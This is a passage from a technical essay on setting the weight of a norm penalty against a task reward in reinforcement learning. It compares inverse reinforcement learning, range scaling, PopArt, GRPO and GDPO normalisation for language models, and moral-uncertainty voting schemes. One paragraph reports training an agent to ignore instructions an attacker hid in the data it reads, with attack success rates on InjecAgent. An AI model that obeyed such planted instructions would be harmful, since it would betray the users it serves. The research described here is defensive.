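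Because the demonstrations were synthetic, we also know what the demonstrator was trained to value. If the game's 200 points for eating a ghost still counted, the demonstrator's total reward for eating one was −800, and the L1 norm of its four rewards was 1,810, compared with 1,210 for the game's rewards. Matching the game's L1 norm would then have shrunk the penalty from 800 to 535, even if the algorithm had recovered the proportions of the rewards perfectly. The rule gives every demonstrator's rewards the same L1 norm, so someone who cares twice as much about all four events as someone else gets the same numbers.

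The proportions were not perfect either. Noothigattu and colleagues tested their algorithm on an agent that played only for points, and obtained weights of 0.00244, 0.1388, 0.28249 and −0.94917. They considered these almost equivalent to the true rewards because they lead to nearly the same optimal policies. But when the weights are rescaled to match the L1 norm of the true rewards, a ghost is worth 249 points instead of 200, a win 122 instead of 500 and a loss −837 instead of −500. No single multiplier can correct all of these, because demonstrations that identify the best behaviour can leave the proportions undetermined as well as the scale.

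### Counting the dots differently

These norms also depend on the units of the events. Suppose the designer records the share of the maze's dots that Pac-Man eats at each step, rather than the number. Each dot then counts as 1/97, so the game's weight for dots becomes 970 and the learned weight becomes 0.275. Each dot still earns 10 points in the game, and both reward functions assign the same values as before.

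The penalty for eating a ghost still rises, from 930 to about 1,372 if the designer matches L1 norms, from 713 to 1,139 with L2 norms, and from 500 to 970 with the largest values. The rule was supposed to keep the agent's behavior from depending on an arbitrary unit, but it makes the behavior depend on a different one.

Agreeing to measure every event on a scale from 0 to 1, as Abbeel and Ng do, doesn't solve this. The number of dots eaten in a step is 0 or 1, and the share of the maze eaten in a step is 0 or 1/97, so both satisfy the requirement. (Repeating the learning in the new units might also change the proportions, because the algorithm limits the squares of the weights in whatever units it receives.)

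A list of weights is a poor basis for the scale because it leaves out how often each event happens. A game has at most one win but up to 97 dots, yet the L1 norm counts the win reward and the dot reward once each. Returns reflect how often events happen, and they don't change if the designer describes the same events differently.

### Scaling by range

Range scaling, or min-max normalisation, maps the worst return to 0 and the best to 1:

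scaled return = (return − worst return) / (best return − worst return).

Suppose Pac-Man's norm penalty is 1 per ghost eaten. The two capsules allow it to eat at most four ghosts, so the penalty's returns run from −4 to 0. If game scores run from −500, for an immediate death, to 2,170, their range is 2,670. Giving both rewards equal ranges then makes the penalty for each ghost 2,670 / 4, or about 668 points.

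A third capsule would let Pac-Man eat six ghosts and raise the top score to 2,570. The penalty would fall to about 512, so the agent would lose less per violation in a maze with more opportunities to break the norm. If the designer instead defined the worst game as one in which Pac-Man wanders for 1,000 steps and then dies, the penalty would rise to about 918, although no competent agent would play such a game.

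Many designers don't know the extremes in advance and estimate them during training. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the lowest and highest returns observed so far. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with several objectives, sets 0 at the worst possible value and 1 at the best value found so far, and notes that training may become unstable whenever the agent finds a new best value. If the agent discovers a much better way of doing its job, the task reward's range grows, so each point of task reward counts for less and the norm counts for relatively more.

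*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the extremes only from runs with similar preference weights. With a norm penalty, this would make the scale depend on the weight a second time. Runs that put a high weight on the norm would contain few violations, so one violation might span the whole range. The paper also applies the formula to the reward at each step. In a weighted sum, subtracting the minimum from a whole return doesn't change the best policy, but subtracting it at every step can, as a constant did for the courier.

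Designers don't always need to know the range in practice. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) replaces range scaling with a score that compares each sample with the others in its batch. The paper's two methods produced similar trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness, and between helpfulness and humour. This result is useful to designers who want a full set of trade-offs to choose from, but it doesn't help them choose one.

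Extremes are also sensitive to a single odd value. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) therefore divides by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the rewards in a batch. This is sensible for rewards with occasional outliers, but norm violations may themselves be the outliers. If the agent breaks the norm on fewer than 5% of its steps, and the penalty is exactly zero on the rest, both percentiles are zero and the scaling would divide by zero.

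Dividing by the mean can fail in the same way, because a compliant agent's average penalty is close to zero. In a maze-navigation experiment with rewards learned from different users, *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) found that dividing by the mean badly distorted the rewards. The paper's own method, which learns normalised rewards from comparisons, had a higher success rate than dividing by either the mean or the largest reward.

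### PopArt and running normalisation

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduced PopArt, the best-known method for adjusting the scale during training, to replace reward clipping. DQN, an earlier agent for Atari video games, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings would work for many games. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points, but clipping made it worth no more than a pellet.

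PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns the network is learning to predict. The network predicts a normalised value, and multiplying this by σ and adding μ gives the prediction in points. When the statistics change, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so its predictions in points stay the same. For example, with μ = 10 and σ = 5, a normalised value of 2 means 20 points. If μ moves to 12 and σ to 8, PopArt changes the normalised value to 1, which still means 20 points.

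According to van Hasselt and colleagues, the Ms. Pac-Man agent trained with clipped rewards valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the PopArt agent hunted ghosts. PopArt did at least as well as clipping in 32 of 57 games. It did worse in Time Pilot, where its agent rushed to shoot a valuable mothership, while the agent trained with clipped rewards shot at everything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to discounting, which limited both agents to considering rewards in the next dozen or so seconds.

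In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one network on all 57 games. They used a separate mean and standard deviation for each game so that every game would have a similar influence on learning. Without clipping, the median score was 107.0% of human performance with PopArt and 0.3% without it. A network with separate value predictions for each game but no normalisation did slightly worse than the original network, so the improvement came from the rescaling.

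This is strong evidence that normalisation helps a network learn, but it is little help in deciding how large the penalty for a violation should be. The agent plays one game at a time, and multiplying the rewards in Bowling by 100 doesn't change the best way to play it. The scale affects only how strongly each game influences the shared network. When a norm penalty and a task reward apply to the same action, the scale also affects which action is best. Van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish a quantity's natural magnitude from its relative importance. PopArt adjusts for magnitude, but someone still has to decide how important the norm is relative to the task.

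A designer who uses PopArt for two rewards must also decide which values to add. Adding the predictions in points keeps the original exchange rate, while adding the normalised values replaces it with one that depends on how the agent currently behaves. Suppose an episode has a penalty return of −1 if the courier trespasses and 0 if it doesn't, and the standard deviation of the task return stays at 4.

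| Share of episodes with a trespass | Standard deviation of the penalty | Exchange rate after normalising both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.5 | 8 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 40 |

The exchange rate rises fivefold as trespassing becomes rare, although people disapprove of it no more than before. The rate would also be 40 for a robot that trespassed in 99% of episodes, because the standard deviation would be the same. If the robot stops trespassing altogether, the standard deviation falls to zero, and the exchange rate depends on the minimum the programmer has set to prevent division by zero. Hessel and colleagues use a minimum of 0.0001, which in this example would make the penalty for one trespass 40,000 points.

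In Hessel and colleagues' experiments, the statistics also changed as the agent improved, by several orders of magnitude in some games. *K-Score* (2026) criticises ordinary running statistics for this reason and replaces them with a Kalman filter, a method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. This may track a changing return better, but the scale still depends on the agent's behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues calculate their scale from the clips that people have judged and update it every 100,000 steps, so the penalty for a violation depends on which clips are in the collection.

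Later tests also show that normalisation doesn't make training fully independent of scale. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied the rewards in the simple game Catch by 0.001, 1 and 1,000. PopArt raised the score from 0.002 to 0.996 at 1,000, but at 0.001 the agent barely learned with or without it. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) proposes a simpler alternative to PopArt. It also suggests that Adam, a common algorithm for updating neural networks, already neutralises much of the difference in scale when the network has a single value output. But Adam adjusts the update after the rewards have been combined, so it can't correct the ratio between them.

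Researchers disagree about whether to preserve that ratio. *MO-GRPO* (2025) normalises several objectives so that none dominates because of its scale. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) divides all parts of a robot's reward by one common number, because standardising each part separately would erase their relative scale. Erasing the ratio makes sense when it is an accident of the learning algorithm, but not when engineers chose it deliberately. With a learned penalty, the ratio can be deliberate or accidental. If the courier's makers have a reliable noise level and infer a penalty of 4.4 from people's mistakes, normalising replaces that estimate with a number that depends on how often the robot trespasses in training.

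## Normalising each reward when training language models

PopArt rescales a reward using the returns an agent has collected over a long stretch of training. Language model developers usually work with a much smaller sample, a handful of answers to one prompt. If they normalise a norm penalty by itself within that handful, the size they chose for the penalty no longer has any effect. The number of answers that break the norm then determines how much each violation counts.

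### Grading answers against one another

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024, is a standard way to train language models by reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, typically 4 to 32. A program or a second model scores them, and the algorithm converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

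Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and larger advantages cause larger changes. Suppose one of four answers to a maths question is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and the others get −0.5. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

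When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up for each answer, with optional weights, and apply the formula to the total. The division then scales the task reward and the norm penalty by the same factor, so if one violation offset three correct answers before the division, it still does afterwards.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, object that normalising the total discards information. Their method normalises each reward first and adds the results. For reward *k* of answer *j*,

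A_kj = (r_kj − mean of r_k in the group) / standard deviation of r_k in the group,

and the answer's advantage is w₁A₁ⱼ + w₂A₂ⱼ + … GDPO then standardises these sums once more over the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Their main example has two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. The table leaves out the final step over the batch.

| Rewards of answer 1 | Rewards of answer 2 | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
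| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |

Under GRPO, an answer that beats its rival on both rewards gets the same advantage as one that beats it on a single reward, whereas under GDPO it gets twice the advantage. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also separate these cases, giving advantages of ±1 when an answer wins on both rewards and ±0.5 when it wins on one. Liu and colleagues tested that option as well.

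### GDPO's experiments

All the models in the experiments are small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For tool use, Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 4,000 requests that call for external software functions, with four answers per request. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured how well the function calls matched the correct ones. The other was 1 if the output had the required format and 0 if not. For mathematics, they trained three models on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 answers per problem, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for staying under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For code, they rewarded a DeepSeek-R1 model for passing tests, for brevity and, in some runs, for code that ran without errors.

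| Test and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 1.5B | accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME maths, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME maths, DeepSeek-R1 7B | accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
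| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1 7B | tests passed | 47.3% | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| | over the length limit | 83.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

GDPO usually did better than GRPO, but on some of the easier maths tests GRPO was ahead by up to a percentage point. With the third reward for code, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs were shorter and had fewer errors. The version of GRPO without the division did worst on tool use, where the model got the format right 0% of the time. On AIME, a hard American competition, both methods left the models slightly to considerably less accurate than before training, a trade-off for shorter answers.

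None of these rewards is a social or moral norm. A program can check format, length and the absence of errors exactly, and a proof that is too long doesn't wrong anyone. The experiments therefore test how well a model learns several rules at once, not whether it gives each rule the importance people think it deserves.

### When weights fail

In the maths experiment, the models reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, and their accuracy fell during those steps. Liu and colleagues tried to fix this in the 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always upwards. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They conclude that when one reward is much easier than another, the model may keep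 maximising the easy one whatever the weights are.

Their solution is to give the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. Here, a short answer received the length reward only if it was correct. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO with the same condition reached 53.3%, and 29.2% of its answers were overlong. Lowering the length weight now steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as expected.

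Complying with a norm is often easier than completing the task, since an agent can comply by doing nothing, as many of the agents in NormGym's café did. If a developer followed the maths recipe and rewarded compliance only on completed tasks, a violation during a failed attempt would not reduce the reward. To put the norm first, the developer would have to do the reverse and give the task reward only to compliant answers.

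### What happens to a norm penalty

Suppose a penalty is −*c* for an answer that breaks a norm and 0 for one that keeps it, and *m* of the *G* answers in a group break it. The standard deviation of the penalty is

c × √(m(G − m) / (G(G − 1))).

GDPO divides by this number, so *c* cancels. After the division, the gap between a compliant answer and a violating one is

√(G(G − 1) / (m(G − m))),

which depends only on how many answers break the norm. Penalties of 1 and 100 give the same signal. With 16 answers, the numbers are as follows.

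| Answers that break the norm | Score of a violating answer | Score of a compliant answer | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 | no signal |
| 1 | −3.75 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 4 | −1.68 | 0.56 | 2.2 |
| 8 | −0.97 | 0.97 | 1.9 |
| 15 | −0.25 | 3.75 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 0 | – | no signal |

(These figures use the version of the standard deviation that produces the ±0.71 above. The other common version, which divides by *G* instead of *G* − 1, gives gaps of 4.1 for one violation and 2 for eight.)

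Suppose that on one prompt, one answer in 16 is curt with a customer, for which the developer set a penalty of 1. On another, eight answers in 16 reveal a patient's medical record, and the penalty is 100. After normalisation, the gap is 4.0 for curtness and 1.9 for the leak, so each curt answer counts about twice as much as each leak. If all 16 answers reveal the record, the model learns nothing about privacy from that prompt. The final step over the batch can't restore the difference in severity, because it divides the results for every prompt by the same number.

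Severity still counts within a group, sometimes too much. If a curt answer has a penalty of 1, a leak has a penalty of 100 and the other 14 answers are clean, the two fall below the clean answers by 0.04 and 4.0 after normalisation. The curt answer's gap would be 100 times as large if the leak were not in the group.

The exchange rate also varies from prompt to prompt, because GDPO divides the task reward by its own standard deviation. Suppose only one of 16 answers solves a hard question, and that answer and seven others break the norm. With equal weights, the correct answer scores 3.75 for the task and −0.97 for the norm, a total of 2.78. A compliant answer that fails the task scores −0.25 and 0.97, a total of 0.72. Training therefore reinforces the violating answer more strongly, even if the developer set a penalty of 100 against a task reward of 1. If the developer had added the rewards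 before normalising, the violating answer's total going into normalisation would have been −99, far below that of every compliant answer.

In some groups, every answer that breaks the norm solves the task and every compliant answer fails. The two sets of normalised scores are then equal and opposite, so they cancel when weighted equally. Liu and colleagues give a three-answer example of this, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1, and state that GDPO yields non-zero advantages. Each reward's advantages are non-zero on their own, but the two add up to zero for every answer. In such a group, a norm weight above 1 favours the norm and a weight below 1 favours the task, whatever the size of the penalty.

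The same arithmetic may partly explain the trouble with weights. As violations of the length limit fall from eight in 16 to one in 16, the gap roughly doubles, which offsets halving the weight. This can't be the full explanation, because changing the weights hardly affected GRPO's results either.

In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule that, on each prompt, GDPO in effect divides a reward's weight by the reward's standard deviation in that prompt's group. They add that this matters little for yes-or-no rewards with groups of four, where the standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58. It matters more in larger groups. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes training software that compares up to about 200 individual steps by an agent rather than four whole runs. The largest possible normalised score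 is about 14 in a pool of 200, compared with 1.5 in a group of four.

A learned penalty usually comes from a network whose output varies slightly even between harmless answers. When every answer to a prompt is compliant, GDPO stretches these small differences to the same spread that real violations would have on other prompts. Olaleye and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with their length reward, which varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among usable answers. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under GRPO, the noise in the training signal grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. A developer can reduce the problem by rounding the learned penalty to yes or no, but must then choose a threshold.

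### The defence of separate normalisation

Defenders of GDPO point mainly to better training. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, argue that giving each reward its own divisor stops any of them from dominating because of its units. Their models answered questions about images roughly 2% more accurately on average with GDPO than with GRPO. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, combined a reward for correct answers with one for speed. Without separate normalisation, learning was noisier and slower and reached a lower peak. GDPO also works for rewards that aren't yes-or-no, such as the accuracy, coverage and fluency of captions in *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026). Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposer*, used GDPO to train a model that turns music files into readable code. The rewards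 in all four papers measure quality, speed or format, and none is a norm.

As with PopArt, the argument is weaker when someone chose the reward sizes on purpose. Ye and colleagues prove that GRPO can't distinguish between two answers with the same total reward, and treat this as a flaw. But if the weights express the trade-offs a developer wants, two answers with the same total are equally good, so treating them alike is not a flaw.

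Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use yes-or-no costs that are closer to norms. These record whether an agent in a grid world stepped on lava or let its battery run low. They also tested the method on a driving benchmark. They found training more stable when they normalised the task reward and each cost separately, though they acknowledge that this doesn't preserve the original objective. Normalising discards the penalty's size, but this does less harm in their system because the algorithm keeps adjusting each weight until violations reach a target rate, such as 1%. They also object that with a shared divisor, changing the weight of one cost alters the relative weights of the others. This can't happen within one group, because a shared divisor preserves ratios, but changing a weight can affect how much different groups contribute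 to the update.

### Rewards that overlap

Equalising the spread of each reward doesn't equalise their influence if several rewards measure nearly the same thing. Suppose a developer learns one penalty for rudeness and another for condescension from the same people's judgements. Most answers that break one norm will also break the other. According to Olaleye and colleagues, a reward's influence on the sum is its own weight plus the weight of every other reward multiplied by the correlation between the two. If both penalties have a weight of 0.5 and their correlation is 0.9, each has an influence of 0.95, almost double what it would have alone.

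Olaleye and colleagues tested a correction called whitening, which transforms the rewards so that they no longer correlate before adding them. This can make the effective weight of a reward negative. With two rewards of weights *a* and *b*, the one with the smaller weight changes sign when the correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²).

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit on the correlation is 0.55. In the maths experiment, correctness had a weight of 1 and format had a weight of 0.3, and their correlation was about 0.98 early in training. The format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. If the smaller weight had belonged to a norm that successful answers usually followed, the method would have trained the model to break that norm. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a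 similar method that also uses whitening. Meituan applied it to its LongCat-Flash model, and the model's writing and instruction following improved.

The same experiments weaken the general case for GDPO. With three rewards for tool use, GDPO scored 0.446 on new problems and GRPO scored 0.397. But with two rewards, GRPO was slightly ahead, at 0.479 to 0.474. With four, GRPO matched or exceeded GDPO in both runs that Olaleye and colleagues checked.

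*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) adds the rewards first, as GRPO does, but divides the total by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between them. Correlations don't depend on units, so a large reward can't dominate the divisor. The total keeps the developer's weights, and a penalty of 100 still counts for 100 times as much as a penalty of 1. Keeping this exchange rate didn't prevent good training. Models trained with CorrGRPO passed more coding tests on average than models trained with GDPO at all four sizes, by between 1 and 2.6 percentage points.

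### Failures that good scores can offset

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, criticise GDPO for a different reason. Because it averages the normalised rewards, a high score on one can make up for a serious failure on another. They replace the average with a soft minimum,

−(1/k) × ln(average of exp(−k × normalised reward)),

which is close to the average when *k* is small and close to the lowest score when *k* is large. In the earlier example of the hard question, a soft minimum with *k* = 1 gives the violating answer that solves it −0.28 and a compliant failure 0.18, so training now favours compliance.

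Montero and colleagues trained models on medical questions with 5 to 17 yes-or-no criteria per question and tested them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 questions. At 14 billion parameters, GDPO's best score during training averaged 0.207 and its final score averaged 0.042. The soft minimum reached 0.254 and finished at 0.217. Separate normalisation can't be the only cause of the late decline, because GRPO with a weighted total fell just as far, from 0.232 to 0.039. Montero and colleagues also multiplied each criterion by its stated priority before normalising it. By the calculation above, that multiplication cancels, so the priorities had almost no effect on GDPO or the soft minimum. Like GDPO, the soft minimum discards the size of a norm penalty, but it gives more influence to whichever score is lowest.

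*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, reports four failed attempts with GDPO variants and warns against normalising every minor reward alongside correctness. The evidence is weak because one of the runs was unstable and another ran out of memory, but the recommended fix, making minor rewards depend on correctness, is the same as Liu and colleagues'.

Two of the refinements deal with rewards that are recognisably norms or close to them. In *CorrGRPO*, an agent earns 1 for completing a user's task and 1 for not carrying out instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data it reads. On InjecAgent, a test the agents hadn't trained on, attacks succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter model 6.2% of the time after training with CorrGRPO and 13.5% after training with GRPO. On the benchmark used for training, the smallest model completed 95% of its tasks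 when there was no attack, compared with 52% under GRPO, but 1.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with none under GRPO. Hu and colleagues gave the two rewards equal weight, and their results don't show whether people would accept more successful attacks in exchange for more completed tasks.

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to talk with simulated dementia patients. Their norms forbid endorsing or permitting something unsafe, starting an unsafe action, and coercing a patient who is becoming more upset. They apply GDPO's idea to the quality of care, but replace standardised scores with ranks from −1 to 1, because one unusual answer can shift a group's mean and give all the tied answers a negative score. They keep safety out of the sum. A conversation with a safety violation gets a fixed −λ in place of all its other scores. If every conversation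 in a group is unsafe, training still discourages all of them, whereas GDPO would give no signal.

Song and colleagues state that a violating conversation always scores below every safe one in its group, but this is true only if λ is greater than 5. They add up ranks on five measures with equal weight, so a safe conversation that comes last on every measure gets a score of −5.

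## Giving the task and the norm equal votes

PopArt and GDPO divide rewards by their spread mainly to help a network learn. Some philosophers argue for a similar division on grounds of fairness. They say that if nobody knows how to convert one measure of value into another, each should have the same influence on the decision, whatever its units. For the courier, this would mean giving the task reward and the norm penalty equal influence.

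### Comparing value across people and theories

Economists have long struggled to say whether Alice's preference for coffee over tea is stronger than Bob's preference for beer over vodka. Choices between lotteries reveal the ratios between the strengths of one person's preferences but don't fix the unit, as with trespassing and queue-jumping. Alice's and Bob's preferences are therefore measured in different units, and their choices don't show how to convert between them.

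Moral philosophers face the same problem when they are unsure which moral theory is correct. A popular proposal is to weight each theory's evaluation of an option by one's credence (degree of belief) in the theory, and to choose the option with the highest total. This requires putting the theories' evaluations on a common scale. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a policy that halves average wellbeing but quadruples the population. Average utilitarianism forbids the policy and total utilitarianism requires it, but neither theory contains the information needed to compare the wrong of adopting it under the first theory with the wrong of rejecting it under the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, some philosophers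 think the problem can't be solved and would give up weighing theories against each other.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues instead look for a rule that gives theories with equal credence "equal say". They consider only rules based on statistics of each theory's values and don't argue that such rules are better than other ways of comparing theories.

### Variance or range

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range scaling, which treats the gap between the best and worst options as equal for every theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that this favours theories that sort options into two classes. Suppose Sophie is 99% sure of a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% sure of a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Range scaling makes the lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives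 of agony on the first, so Sophie must tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in the second theory were 0.000001%.

Equalising variances weakens a yes-or-no norm penalty when about half the options break the norm. For a given range, variance is highest when half the options are at each end, so this scaling shrinks an evenly split penalty more than a task reward with a few outliers. Suppose half of 100 options break a norm, and 98 of the 100 have a task reward of 0, one has 10 and one has −10. The penalty for a violation would be 20 units of task reward with equal ranges, but 2.8 with equal variances.

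Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments for variance. One starts from the fact that a theory that values all options equally has no influence on any decision. It treats each theory's values as coordinates in space and measures a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of this kind. With ordinary straight-line distance, the result is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values. If distance means the largest difference on any one axis, the same argument supports range scaling.

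The other argument comes from the study of voting power. It is based on how much a small increase in credence in a theory would improve the expected decision by that theory's own standards, when we know nothing about the other theories. Only variance scaling makes this improvement equal for all theories. But if we count only how often the extra credence changes the decision, and not how much the change matters, the argument supports equalising the average difference between pairs of options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer variance because they think the most natural form of each argument supports it.

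### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, turned these ideas into learning algorithms. They treat each moral theory as a reward function with a fixed credence, and the credences add up to 1. Adding the rewards, weighted by credence, has the familiar problem that decisions depend on the scale of each theory's rewards. In their tests, changing one theory's penalty from −1 to −10 changed the agent's decisions, although both numbers represent the same preferences.

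Their environments are grid-world versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, where X varies from 1 to 10, and the agent can divert it towards someone else. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only harm the agent causes. In one version the agent has three options.

| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
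| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

In Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network and the same voting budget for the episode. At every step, each network casts a positive or negative vote of any size on each action, drawing on its budget. The agent multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Each network learns to vote to maximise its own theory's return.

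This protects the vote from arbitrary units, because multiplying a theory's rewards by 10 doesn't change its budget. It also led to two flaws, one of which Ecoffet and Lehman call stakes insensitivity. In the simplest trolley problem, the agent can only divert the trolley towards one person or do nothing. Both networks spent their whole budget on their preferred action, so the theory with the higher credence won whether two people were in danger or ten. In another version, each episode had two trolley problems, and the agent didn't know in advance how many people would be in danger in the second. The networks then saved some of their budget if few people were in danger in the first, so the result depended partly on the stakes.

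The other flaw is a failure to compromise. With the options in the table, the agent either pushed the man or did nothing, even when the credences were almost equal. It ignored the switch, which avoids the worst result for both theories when X is above 2. The networks could vote this way because they knew their opponent's preferences. When Ecoffet and Lehman sometimes gave the opponent different preferences in training, the agent occasionally chose the switch. (They ran each experiment once, and where Nash voting didn't settle down they picked the result that looked most representative.)

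### Variance voting

Both flaws come from tactical voting, so Ecoffet and Lehman's other algorithm calculates the votes from the theories' values. Let Q_i(s, a) be the return that theory *i* expects if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its usual policy, and let μ_i(s) be the average of Q_i over the *k* available actions. The algorithm calculates

σ_i² = average over the states visited of (1/k) × Σ_a (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s))²

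and takes the action with the highest value of

Σ_i C_i × (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / √(σ_i² + ε),

where C_i is the credence in theory *i* and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

With variance voting, the agent responded to the stakes and also found the compromise. In the experiment, it chose the switch when the credences were similar, and more often as X grew. If we treat each episode as one decision and average the variances over all values of X from 1 to 10, the switch wins the vote at equal credence once X is above about 3.3.

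Each theory's estimate of its return has to allow for the votes it may lose later. In another version, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the man. With Q-learning, a standard method that assumes the best possible next action, the utilitarian network voted for the lie because its estimate assumed it would also control the next step. It often lost the next vote, so the agent lied but didn't push the man, which is bad under both theories. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by updating each network's estimates with the action the agent actually took next.

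Once the σ values settle, variance voting is equivalent to training one agent on a weighted sum, with weights C_i/σ_i. It is therefore another rule for choosing the weight on a norm penalty. With two voters, the exchange rate is

(C_norm / C_task) × (σ_task / σ_norm) × penalty for one violation.

Unlike PopArt and GDPO, variance voting measures the spread over the actions available in each state, whether or not the agent takes them, so good behaviour doesn't by itself increase the penalty for each violation.

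### The courier's tie

If the courier's only options are the long route (worth 10) and the shortcut (worth 14, with a norm penalty of 1), each reward's standard deviation is half the gap between its two values. Subtracting each reward's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the shortcut +1 from the task and −1 from the norm, and gives the long route the reverse. At equal credence, both routes score zero.

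The tie doesn't depend on how severe the violation is. A penalty of 1,000 also becomes −1 after the division, so a shortcut through a crowd of children would produce the same tie. With 51% of the credence on the task, the robot would take the shortcut in either case. A larger gain doesn't break the tie either, because on the rush order, where the shortcut gains 10, the exchange rate rises from 4 to 10.

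These ties can lead to choices that are worse for both voters. Suppose one shortcut crosses a lawn, with a gain of 4 and a penalty of 1, and another crosses a playground, with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 7. If the robot tosses a coin for each shortcut, it may take the one across the playground and refuse the one across the lawn, for a gain of 1 and a penalty of 7. The opposite choices would have given a gain of 4 and a penalty of 1.

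Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, describes a similar failure that doesn't need ties. An agent divides its credence equally between two theories and is about to learn something that will raise one of them to 60%. Whichever theory gains, the agent will then choose between an option worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. With two options, variance and range scaling both make the gap between the options the same size on each theory, so the agent sides with the more probable theory and takes the option worth 5 and 1. Before the agent learns anything, the expected value of this plan on either theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always taking the other option would give 4.

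Ecoffet and Lehman's formula avoids the constant ties because it averages the variance over many situations before dividing. Suppose half the courier's deliveries offer a shortcut across a lawn, with a penalty of 1, and half offer one through a playground, with a penalty of 7. Each shortcut adds 4 to the task reward. The standard deviation is then 2 for the task and √((0.5² + 3.5²)/2) = 2.5 for the norm. At equal credence, one unit of penalty counts as much as 2/2.5 = 0.8 units of task reward.

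| Shortcut | Gain | Penalty | Cost in task reward | Robot takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawn | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | shortcut |
| Playground | 4 | 7 | 5.6 | long route |

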